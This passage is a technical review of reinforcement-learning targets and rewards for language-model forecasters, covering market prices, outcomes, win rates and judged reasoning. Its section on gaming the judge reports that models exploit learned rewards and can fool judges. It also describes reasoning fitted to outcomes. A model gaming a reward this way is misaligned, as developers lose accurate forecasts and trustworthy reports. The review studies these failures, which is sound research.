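Only persistent errors in the price matter, because errors that differ randomly from one market to the next average out, as luck in the outcomes does. These random errors are also much smaller than the noise in the outcomes. A price that is typically off by ten points in either direction has an error variance of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a single coin toss.

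Developers rarely know b or n. They can't observe p, so they can only estimate b from many resolved markets, and n depends on which events the model treats as alike. But the formula can still show when a subject has too few events. Even if all 20 US presidential elections since 1948 were comparable, their outcomes would be a worse guide to a close race than a market price ten points off.

### An early price, a later price and the outcome

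Lee and colleagues study this trade-off with a small simulated network of events based on the SpaceX question. A developer can choose one of three targets for the December forecast: the December price, the February price (which reflects the preliminary test's result), or the March outcome.

The simulation adds errors, some persistent and some random, to the traders' estimates of the chance of a good test, the chance of success after a good test, and the chance of success after a bad one. It then averages each kind of target over N similar events and measures how far the average is from the hidden probability. The early price varies least but has the largest bias, the outcome varies most but has the smallest bias, and the later price is between them on both measures.

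The earlier SpaceX numbers show why the later price can be the best of the three. The test has a 60% chance of going well, and the launch then succeeds with probability 90% or 30%, so p is 66% in December. Suppose traders wrongly give the test only a 40% chance, and also overstate the chance of success by three points after either result. The December price is then

0.4 × 0.93 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.57,

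nine points too low. The February price is 93% or 33%. Over many launches it averages 69%, because the tests go well as often as they really do and not as often as traders expected. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points, are:

| Similar events | December price | February price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 30 | 47 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 500 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

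The early price is the best training target with ten events or fewer, the later price is best with about 12 to 150, and the outcome is best with more. Lee and colleagues also found that the later price did best with a moderate number of events and a large error about the intermediate step. Using the later price also lets developers train on questions that have not resolved yet.

### Levy's runs on market prices

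Levy switched to training on market prices after the coin-flip experiment, in which the model had learned much better from exact probabilities than from random outcomes. The training set was the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. Each question came with its resolution rules and a short news summary written by another language model, and the target was the market price when the summary was made.

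The reward was the negative *cross-entropy* between forecast and price. This is the logarithmic score averaged over the two outcomes, using the price as the probability of "yes". It is highest when the forecast equals the price. A forecast of 50% gets −0.69 whatever the price. Levy set a minimum reward of −5.

Training made one pass through the questions, with two runs for each size of model. The last 128 questions of the pass served as the test, since the model had not seen them before:

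| Model | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | |

At the start, all three Qwen models did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. A model can only score that badly by making confident forecasts that the market prices did not support, so training on those prices must have removed many of them. By the end, the small models were closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, a much larger model that barely beat always saying 50%. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did.

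The comparison measures distance from market prices, not accuracy about events. The small models had been trained to match those prices and Claude had not. Levy reports in the October 2026 note that eight of the 1,024 summaries in the two settings contained the exact market price or one close to it. Four of these were in the setting shown above, where they could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, compared with a gap to Claude of 0.2 to 0.3.

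Larger models did not get closer to the market, and the best and worst runs both came from the largest size. Levy concludes that the short summaries limited what any model could achieve. That is plausible, but part of the remaining loss was unavoidable because cross-entropy includes the uncertainty in the price itself. A model that copies a price of 10% exactly still scores −0.33. Some runs may have been closer to the best possible score than they appear.

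Bad information could still produce an extreme forecast. One question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by 11 July 2025. The summary contained the false claim that strikes just after the announcement had already settled the question as "yes". The trained model's forecast was 100%, while the market stood at 0.6%. Training on a better target teaches a model how to turn evidence into a probability, but it doesn't correct errors in that evidence.

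### Levy's runs on outcomes

The runs on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus ended up forecasting 50% for everything, the opposite of the collapse to 0% or 100%. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes, but these runs differed from the price runs in more than the target. The questions came from other sites, and instead of receiving a news summary, the models had to look for evidence in old versions of Wikipedia articles, with up to five requests per question.

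A model that finds no useful evidence cannot distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If about half the events happened, its best forecast under the Brier score is 50% for all of them. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also warns that outcome rewards may encourage models to repeat the base rate in some training setups. Poor evidence could therefore explain much of the result, whether or not the outcomes are noisy.

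Levy kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation in both sets of runs, which further complicates the comparison. The division should do far more harm when training on outcomes than on prices, because a price gives each question one fixed target, like the answer to a mathematics problem. But with outcomes, it pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, so it doesn't explain why they settled at 50%.

Outcome rewards have worked with larger models and relatively few questions. Thinking Machines used 1,024 questions, twice as many as Levy's price runs, and *Future-as-Label* used 5,120. Levy's results show that prices can train a small model quickly, but they don't rule out that outcomes could also do so.

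### Can a model trained on prices beat the market?

Lee and colleagues argue that training only on market prices makes it hard to produce a forecaster that beats the market. The reward is highest when the forecast equals the price, so a model loses reward if it moves its forecast away from the price to reflect evidence that traders have missed. If the price is 60% and the evidence supports 75%, a forecast of 75% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.0225, while a forecast of 60% gets none.

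The objection is strongest for errors that similar markets share, because the model would inherit them. The random errors of individual markets would partly cancel, because a model that sees only the news learns the average price that goes with that kind of news. It could therefore do better than a thinly traded market whose price one careless trader has moved. A model that only matched the markets would still be useful, because most questions people might ask have no market.

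How large are the shared errors? Estimates vary a good deal with the subject and the time at which researchers take the price.

- **Personal goals.** Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on Manifold in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. "Yes" came true 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For markets about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points.
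- **Basketball.** In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), Polymarket's prices before NBA games had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.027. Adjusting them with a curve fitted to other games made it slightly worse, at 0.034.
- **American football.** *How often does the best team win?* (2017) found no evidence of bias in betting odds across four North American sports. The football odds did imply that home teams would win 58.9% of games on average, and they won 56.3%.
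- **The last minutes.** Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analysed 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports contracts. Prices matched observed frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but departed from them sharply as it neared expiry.

The break-even formula, applied to the Manifold figures, gives about 130 comparable events for the personal goals and about 3,000 for outside events when p is near 50%. On this evidence, it is hard to find a better target than the price for ordinary questions. But larger errors in opposite directions can offset each other in an average, as in the political and weather markets that *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* compared. Moshrefi's result is also a reason not to take a "later price" from the final minutes of trading.

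Prices with low average bias can still be uninformative. Chen and colleagues found that the main flaw in the prices for personal goals was their failure to separate people who would succeed from those who would not. Correcting the prices' overstatement with a curve learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. A model trained on such prices would also learn to separate these people poorly.

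Prices in thinly traded markets are even less reliable. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, and the effects were larger in markets with fewer traders. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the price less weight in training when few people have traded.

### Mixing prices with outcomes

A target can combine the market price and the outcome. Weighting the price at 30% and the outcome at 70% cuts the target's variance by about half (0.7² = 0.49) and reduces a ten-point error in the price to three points. With p = 0.5 and a ten-point price error, this mixture is better than the price alone once there are about 14 comparable events, and better than outcomes alone until there are about 140. It also gives the model some reward for being right when the market is wrong.

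A version of this idea predates reinforcement learning on forecasts. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write many forecasts for past questions and kept those with a better Brier score than the crowd (the combined forecast on a prediction site). This selection could make the trained model overconfident, because a forecast that is too extreme can still beat the crowd by luck, so they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's.

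When the crowd said 60%, for example, and the event happened, the researchers kept forecasts between 60% and 75%. They then averaged each one with the crowd's forecast, which gave targets between 60% and 67.5%. Of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, 13,253 passed these tests, and they trained GPT-4 to imitate the 6,000 most recent.

The limit reduces the push towards extremes but does not remove it. Suppose the crowd correctly says 70% and the kept forecasts are spread evenly over the allowed range. They average 77.5% when the event happens and 62.5% when it doesn't, so their overall average is

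0.7 × 77.5% + 0.3 × 62.5% = 73%.

Averaging with the crowd brings this down to 71.5%. This is still slightly too high because the range extends equally far in both directions, and upward moves are more common. A weighted mixture avoids this error. With 15% of the weight on the outcome and the rest on the crowd's 70% forecast, the target is 74.5% if the event happens and 59.5% if it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance of happening, the average target is exactly 70%.

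The excess did no visible harm. On the validation questions, the full system was slightly underconfident and rarely gave very low probabilities. Its Brier score on 914 test questions was 0.179, compared with 0.186 without the trained model and 0.149 for the crowd. A weighted average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts scored 0.146, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the crowd's lacked.

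More recently, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the mixture in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*. They trained GPT-4o to predict whether announced company takeovers would go through. The share price of the company being bought implies a probability that the deal will succeed. If the buyer offers $50 a share and the shares would fall to $40 without a deal, a price of $48 implies a chance of about 80%.

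The training target gave the implied probability a weight of 30% when the deal was announced, and this weight fell to zero as the deal approached its resolution. The researchers took the price from seven days after the forecast date, to give the market time to absorb the news. On 404 later deals, the results were:

| Training target | Brier score, classes weighted equally | Part due to miscalibration |
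|---|---|---|
| Price and outcome | 0.151 | 0.039 |
| Outcome only | 0.181 | 0.081 |

Without the price, miscalibration doubled, although the model separated good deals from bad ones slightly better. The researchers mixed in the price because they thought training on outcomes alone encourages overconfidence, and this result fits that view.

The benefit may be smaller in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o learned by imitating written examples, which teaches a model to write the numbers in those examples instead of their average. A model trained on seven similar deals labeled 100% and three labeled 0% will usually write 100%. With a Brier reward, writing 70% would get a higher reward on average than writing 100%.

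The trained model also beat the market, whose implied probabilities scored 0.199 even after recalibration. This shows that a model can learn partly from prices and still improve on them, but the measure exaggerates the lead. It gives the few failed deals as much total weight as the many successful ones, so it is no longer a proper score for the actual probabilities. If 85% of deals succeed and nothing distinguishes them from the rest in advance, the correct forecast of 85% scores 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Jajal and colleagues trained their model on extra copies of failed deals, which suits such a measure.

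### Win rates in American football

When similar situations recur often enough, the observed frequency of the outcome can be the target, without a market. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* on the chance that a team will win a National Football League (NFL) game in progress.

Rewarding each forecast by the game's actual result failed for two reasons, the first of which was noise. In a playoff game described in *nflWAR* (2018), the Kansas City Chiefs led the Tennessee Titans 21–3 at half-time, and a well-calibrated statistical model gave them about a 95% chance of winning early in the third quarter. The Chiefs lost 22–21. Scored against that result, the sensible 95% forecast receives a penalty of 0.90, while an absurd 5% forecast would have received almost none. The same result also determines the reward for the forecast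 at every other play in the game.

Training on game results also damaged the model's written reasoning. Each update affects the reasoning as well as the forecast, so the Chiefs' defeat would have reinforced any argument, however poor, that had led to a low forecast. The damage built up over many games. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a similar risk, that a model learns to justify the recorded outcome instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand.

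Singh and colleagues replaced each game's result with the win rate of past teams in a similar state of play. Suppose 200 earlier teams had the ball and a seven-point lead with ten minutes left, and 160 of them won. The target is then 80%, with a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points for a single result at that probability.

They dealt with the reasoning in two ways. In *direct prediction*, the model gives a probability without writing any reasoning first. With a *gradient mask*, the model still reasons, but the training update uses only the part of the answer that states the forecast. A game's outcome therefore doesn't directly reinforce or discourage any argument, though the reasoning can still change because the same parameters produce both parts. The masked model's forecast still followed from its reasoning after training,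 whereas ordinary training corrupted the reasoning.

With direct prediction, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model without special training. But the two models had the same Brier score, so the general-purpose model was probably slightly better at separating likely winners from unlikely ones. A simple table-based estimator also matched that score. The market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live game information that the others lacked.

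The model's tie with the table is unsurprising, because the target is itself a kind of table. Training a model to match win rates doesn't reward it for forecasting better than those rates, just as training it on market prices doesn't reward it for beating the market. If the description of the game omits a quarterback's injury, the target doesn't reflect the injury, and a model that takes it into account loses reward. The experiment is good evidence that a less noisy target can produce calibrated forecasts, but it gives little reason to use a language model to forecast football games.

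### Events with few precedents

Football suits this method unusually well. The data set in *How often does the best team win?* alone contains 2,560 NFL games, all played to a fixed length and scored in the same way. Someone still has to decide which situations count as similar. A narrow group has few cases, so its win rate is noisy, but widening the group biases the win rate by mixing in situations with different chances of winning.

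Elections and wars often have too few close precedents to give a reliable frequency. With five close precedents and a true chance of 50%, the observed frequency would typically be off by 22 percentage points, so a liquid market could be quite badly biased and still be a better target. Frequencies are most useful for sports, weather, routine economic releases and other events that recur in much the same form.

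For questions with neither a market nor a useful history, Lee and colleagues suggest using a model's own later forecast as the target. A forecast made in February can use information that wasn't available in December, so it can serve as a target for the December forecast. This would work even for questions that never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT had a good effect on English teaching. But it depends on the later forecast being accurate. If the model is already overconfident in February, training on those forecasts will make it overconfident in December.

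## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the forecast

A market price or a win rate is a steadier target than a single outcome, but the reward still depends only on the final number. Training applies that same reward to the reasoning. Bereket and Leskovec note that GRPO and RLOO treat a full response as one action and give every token in it the same advantage.

### How luck reaches the argument

Take the SpaceX question in December, when the hidden probability is 66%. One answer considers what would follow from a good and a bad preliminary test, and ends at 66%. Another notes that the company's last launch succeeded, concludes that this one will too, and ends at 100%. With the Brier reward and no division by the standard deviation, their advantages are:

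| Answer | Launch succeeds (66%) | Launch fails (34%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers both test results, says 66% | −0.06 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Argues from the last launch, says 100% | +0.06 | −0.28 | −0.06 |

About two times in three, training makes the careless argument more likely. The argument scores worse on average, so if similar arguments appear in hundreds of questions, training will eventually make them less likely. But a claim about one particular engine may appear in only one question, and if that launch succeeds, training will reinforce the claim with no other outcomes to correct it.

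Useful steps get equally erratic credit. Suppose a search moves the forecast from 50% to the correct 66%, which improves the expected Brier score by 0.026. Based on the outcome, the search gets a credit of +0.13 if the launch succeeds and −0.19 if it fails.

### Reasons that fit the outcome

Rewarding the reasoning along with the forecast could teach a model to argue towards a result. If a launch succeeded, answers that dismissed a reported engine fault probably gave higher forecasts, so training reinforces the dismissal as well as the number. On the next launch, the model may dismiss a fault that matters. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls reasoning fitted to outcomes in this way a "possible leakage pathway" and cites no experiment that isolates it.

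The closest evidence is from the football experiment, where training on game results damaged the model's written reasoning until Singh and colleagues stopped applying the update to it. The experiment covered only one task, and the reasoning may simply have got worse rather than come to fit the results.

There is better support for a weaker claim, that a correct forecast is only weak evidence of good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the general version in its title. For forecasting, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, measured what share of the sources cited by six models also appeared in a collection of relevant evidence that another model had put together after the event. When the models could search, the share was 63.7% for correct forecasts and 61.5% for wrong ones. When they also had to draw a graph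 of causes, the gap was larger, at 62.6% against 48.0%.

That measure can undervalue good reasoning. If someone had good reasons to expect the launch to fail, the evidence they cited will look irrelevant once the launch has succeeded. A developer who used the measure as a reward would be rewarding reasons that fit the outcome.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead looked for errors in the forecasting process. They examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions and verified the errors by hand. Attempts with errors picked the right side about as often as attempts without them. But an unjustified jump from 70% to 100% doesn't affect this measure of accuracy, because both forecasts pick the same side.

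### Lee and colleagues' two proposals

Lee and colleagues propose adding rewards that depend on more than the main outcome. For one of these, a second language model would judge whether the reasoning is appropriate. To make the judge more reliable, experts could compare pairs of explanations for the same question, and developers could train a reward model on the experts' preferences. Turtel and colleagues took a cruder approach to scoring explanations in their Polymarket run, penalizing gibberish and missing explanations.

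The other reward would come from sub-questions, which share causes with the main question. For an election, Lee and colleagues suggest asking whether a candidate will lead in the October polls, or whether two candidates will form an alliance. A model that understands the race should give consistent answers.

Suppose that a model gives Candidate X a 100% chance of winning. Asked separately, it gives X a 60% chance of leading in October, an 85% chance of winning after leading, and a 30% chance of winning after trailing (the numbers are invented). Together these imply

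0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.63.

The model's own answers support 63%, so the developer can see before the election that the 100% has nothing behind it.

A model that was certain of everything would pass this check, but its forecast of the October polls can also be scored against the actual polls. If the model was certain that X would lead the polls and win, but X trailed and still won, it gets a perfect score on the main question and the worst possible score on the sub-question. If the probabilities above are right, X trails and still wins in 12% of elections, or about a fifth of those that X wins. In X's other victories, the polls agree with the result and the overconfident model gets a perfect score on both questions. Sub-questions therefore add evidence, but less than the same number of unrelated questions would.

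Lee and colleagues propose writing some sub-questions in hindsight, about events that turned out to influence the result. These questions would be biased towards "yes", as questions written from news articles are. Their paper is a position paper, and they tested neither proposal.

### A judge that doesn't know the outcome

Chai and colleagues trained forecasters using judgments of their reasoning. Their model, DeepForecaster, started from the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. It searches the web and from time to time summarizes its current probabilities, evidence and remaining questions, then discards the raw search results and continues from the summary. Each stretch of work gets its own reward, so a bad early search and a good later one can receive different rewards.

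The judge, a model called GLM-5.2, never learns how the event turned out. It scores five aspects of each stretch:

- **Search:** whether the model looks for information that could change the forecast, and stops when more searching adds little.
- **Evidence:** whether sources are reliable, current and independent of one another.
- **Inference:** whether the model separates facts from assumptions and considers other scenarios.
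- **Probability:** whether the numbers follow from the evidence.
- **History:** whether the summary preserves the evidence and the doubts accurately.

Each aspect has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the average is rescaled to a reward between 0 and 1. If there is a fabricated fact or an invalid probability, the reward is −1 instead.

One of the probability criteria scores how the model updates its forecast. It awards 2 points for changing the forecast in proportion to new evidence, or for keeping it when there is no relevant new evidence, and 0 for an unsupported or contradictory change. Losing those 2 points lowers the total reward by only 0.067, so the direct penalty for an unsupported jump is small unless the judge also lowers the scores on other criteria.

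In theory, judging each stretch can remove the luck entirely. Chai and colleagues prove that if the judge's score equals the change in expected final reward, training pushes the model in the same direction on average, with less noise. In the earlier example, an ideal judge would credit the search with 0.026 whether or not the launch succeeded. Nobody has shown that a rubric of 0s, 1s and 2s comes close to an ideal judge.

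The researchers first trained the model to imitate good research, and then trained it with the judge's rewards on 680 questions, using either PPO or GRPO. The GRPO version kept the division by the standard deviation. That should do little harm here, because the reward doesn't depend on the outcome. The tests used 126 Polymarket questions from 31 August to 5 September 2026 and 229 from ForecastBench. The table gives Brier scores:

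| Forecaster | Polymarket | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With the summary tool | 0.193 | |
| After imitation training | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 0.199 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.174 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.181 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.205 | 0.184 |
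| Market price | 0.134 | |

The judged rewards accounted for most of the PPO version's improvement on ForecastBench but only a fifth of its improvement on Polymarket, where the summary tool and imitation accounted for the rest. The lead of 0.006 over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too small to establish with 126 questions. The larger models were also tested without the summary tool, which alone improved Qwen's score by 0.028.

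The experiment had no version trained on outcomes with the same questions, so it can't show that rewarding judged reasoning works better than a proper score. The models could also look up market prices, and the rubric accepts a market price as an anchor for a forecast, so part of the improvement may come from copying the market.

The evidence for giving separate rewards within an attempt is mixed. Chai and colleagues also used the rubric to give one reward for a whole attempt, without the summary tool or imitation training. In this setup, PPO worsened the untrained model's Polymarket score to about 0.238, but GRPO reached about 0.162, nearly as good as GRPO with separate rewards.

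### Twenty-six correct forecasts out of 26

DeepForecaster-PPO put 90% or more on one side in 26 of the 126 Polymarket questions, and it was right every time. This is encouraging, since the untrained model was right in only 77% of its forecasts above 80%. But a run of 26 says less than it seems to:

| True success rate | Chance that all 26 are right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 77% |
| 95% | 26% |
| 90% | 6% |
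| 89% | 5% |
| 85% | 1% |

At the 5% significance level, the result rules out only success rates below about 89%. A model that stated 97% on average but was right 90% of the time would be overconfident by seven points and could still have produced this result. The questions also came from a single week, and any dependence between them weakens the evidence further. The GRPO version, which had the same rubric, was right in 27 of 29 such forecasts.

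One example shows what the judge is meant to encourage. The question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a particular week. The PPO model found a reported high of $189.33 and forecast 98%. It then read that only prices after the market's creation counted, checked the time, and consulted a market price that favoured "no". Its forecast fell to 58% and eventually to 45%. The correct answer was "no".

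On ForecastBench, though, further research between the GRPO version's first and last summaries raised its average confidence from 69.8% to 74.9% but did not improve its Brier score, which went from 0.176 to 0.183. This happened even though the rubric penalizes unsupported changes.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

A judge can read only what the model writes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared a model's text with its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. The model had 8 billion parameters, and its developers had trained it for forecasting by reinforcement learning. It answered open-ended questions and gave a probability that each answer was right.

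The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations and estimates whether the answer is correct. The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the model gave a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The difference in ECE was larger in two general-purpose GLM models (0.054 against 0.287, and 0.102 against 0.255), so it can arise without training on forecasting outcomes.

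Much of the probe's advantage could be ordinary recalibration, so it doesn't establish that the forecaster had the right probability internally and failed to report it. The probe learned from thousands of graded answers, as a recalibration curve would, and it was no better than the stated probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a related test on mathematics, one model's recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe.

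The experiments on reasoning are more troubling for a judge. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Some of those moves may also have been chance, since each forecast was an average of only three answers. The model usually accepted fabricated articles as true, but it nearly always cited them, so their influence was easier to see.

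They also made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately, without reasoning. Its answer matched the one it gave after reasoning on 67% of questions, with almost the same stated confidence. Reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. If the forecast is mostly settled before the reasoning begins, rewarding better reasoning may improve the written argument without changing the forecast. This applies less to a model like DeepForecaster, whose searches bring in new evidence, which suggests that judging the searches matters more than judging the argument.

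### Can a model game the judge?

The main objection to judged rewards is that the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists the known problems: models exploit learned rewards more as training proceeds, the rewards favour superficial features such as length, and language-model judges are overconfident and can be fooled by a single token. In forecasting, a judge may score a fluent argument for 95% above a hesitant one for 70% simply because it reads better.

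Even a slight preference of this kind stops a proper score from being proper. Suppose that the reward is the negative Brier score plus a judge's score that rises by s as the forecast goes from 0% to 100%. The average reward is highest at

q = p + s/2.

If the judge's score rises by just 0.02 for every ten percentage points added to the forecast, s is 0.2 and the best forecast is ten points too high. A judge that gives caution higher scores would push forecasts the other way. By contrast, Ye and colleagues add a reward for correct formatting and prove that it leaves the best forecast unchanged, because a model can format any probability correctly.

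DeepForecaster shows no clear sign of gaming, but a single pass through 680 questions is a mild test. Its answers grew 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, although the judge had instructions not to reward length. The increase could reflect more careful research or a judge that still gave longer answers higher scores.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* proposes a judge for which about 80% of the responses scored at 0.8 should be correct, even as the model changes. Checking this for forecasts requires resolved events, so developers again face noisy outcomes and a long wait. These problems matter less here because developers can average many outcomes to test the judge instead of using each one to reward a single argument.

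Another option is to let the judge influence only the reward for the reasoning and keep a proper score for the number. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) offers some support for this separation. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict how human annotators would divide over ambiguous questions. The stated distribution always received a proper reward, while the reasoning received either a proper reward or one that favoured the most popular answer. Changing the reasoning reward made no robust difference to the predictions. But there were only three runs of each version, neither reasoning reward came from a judge, and the annotators' full distribution was known, whereas an election gives only one outcome.
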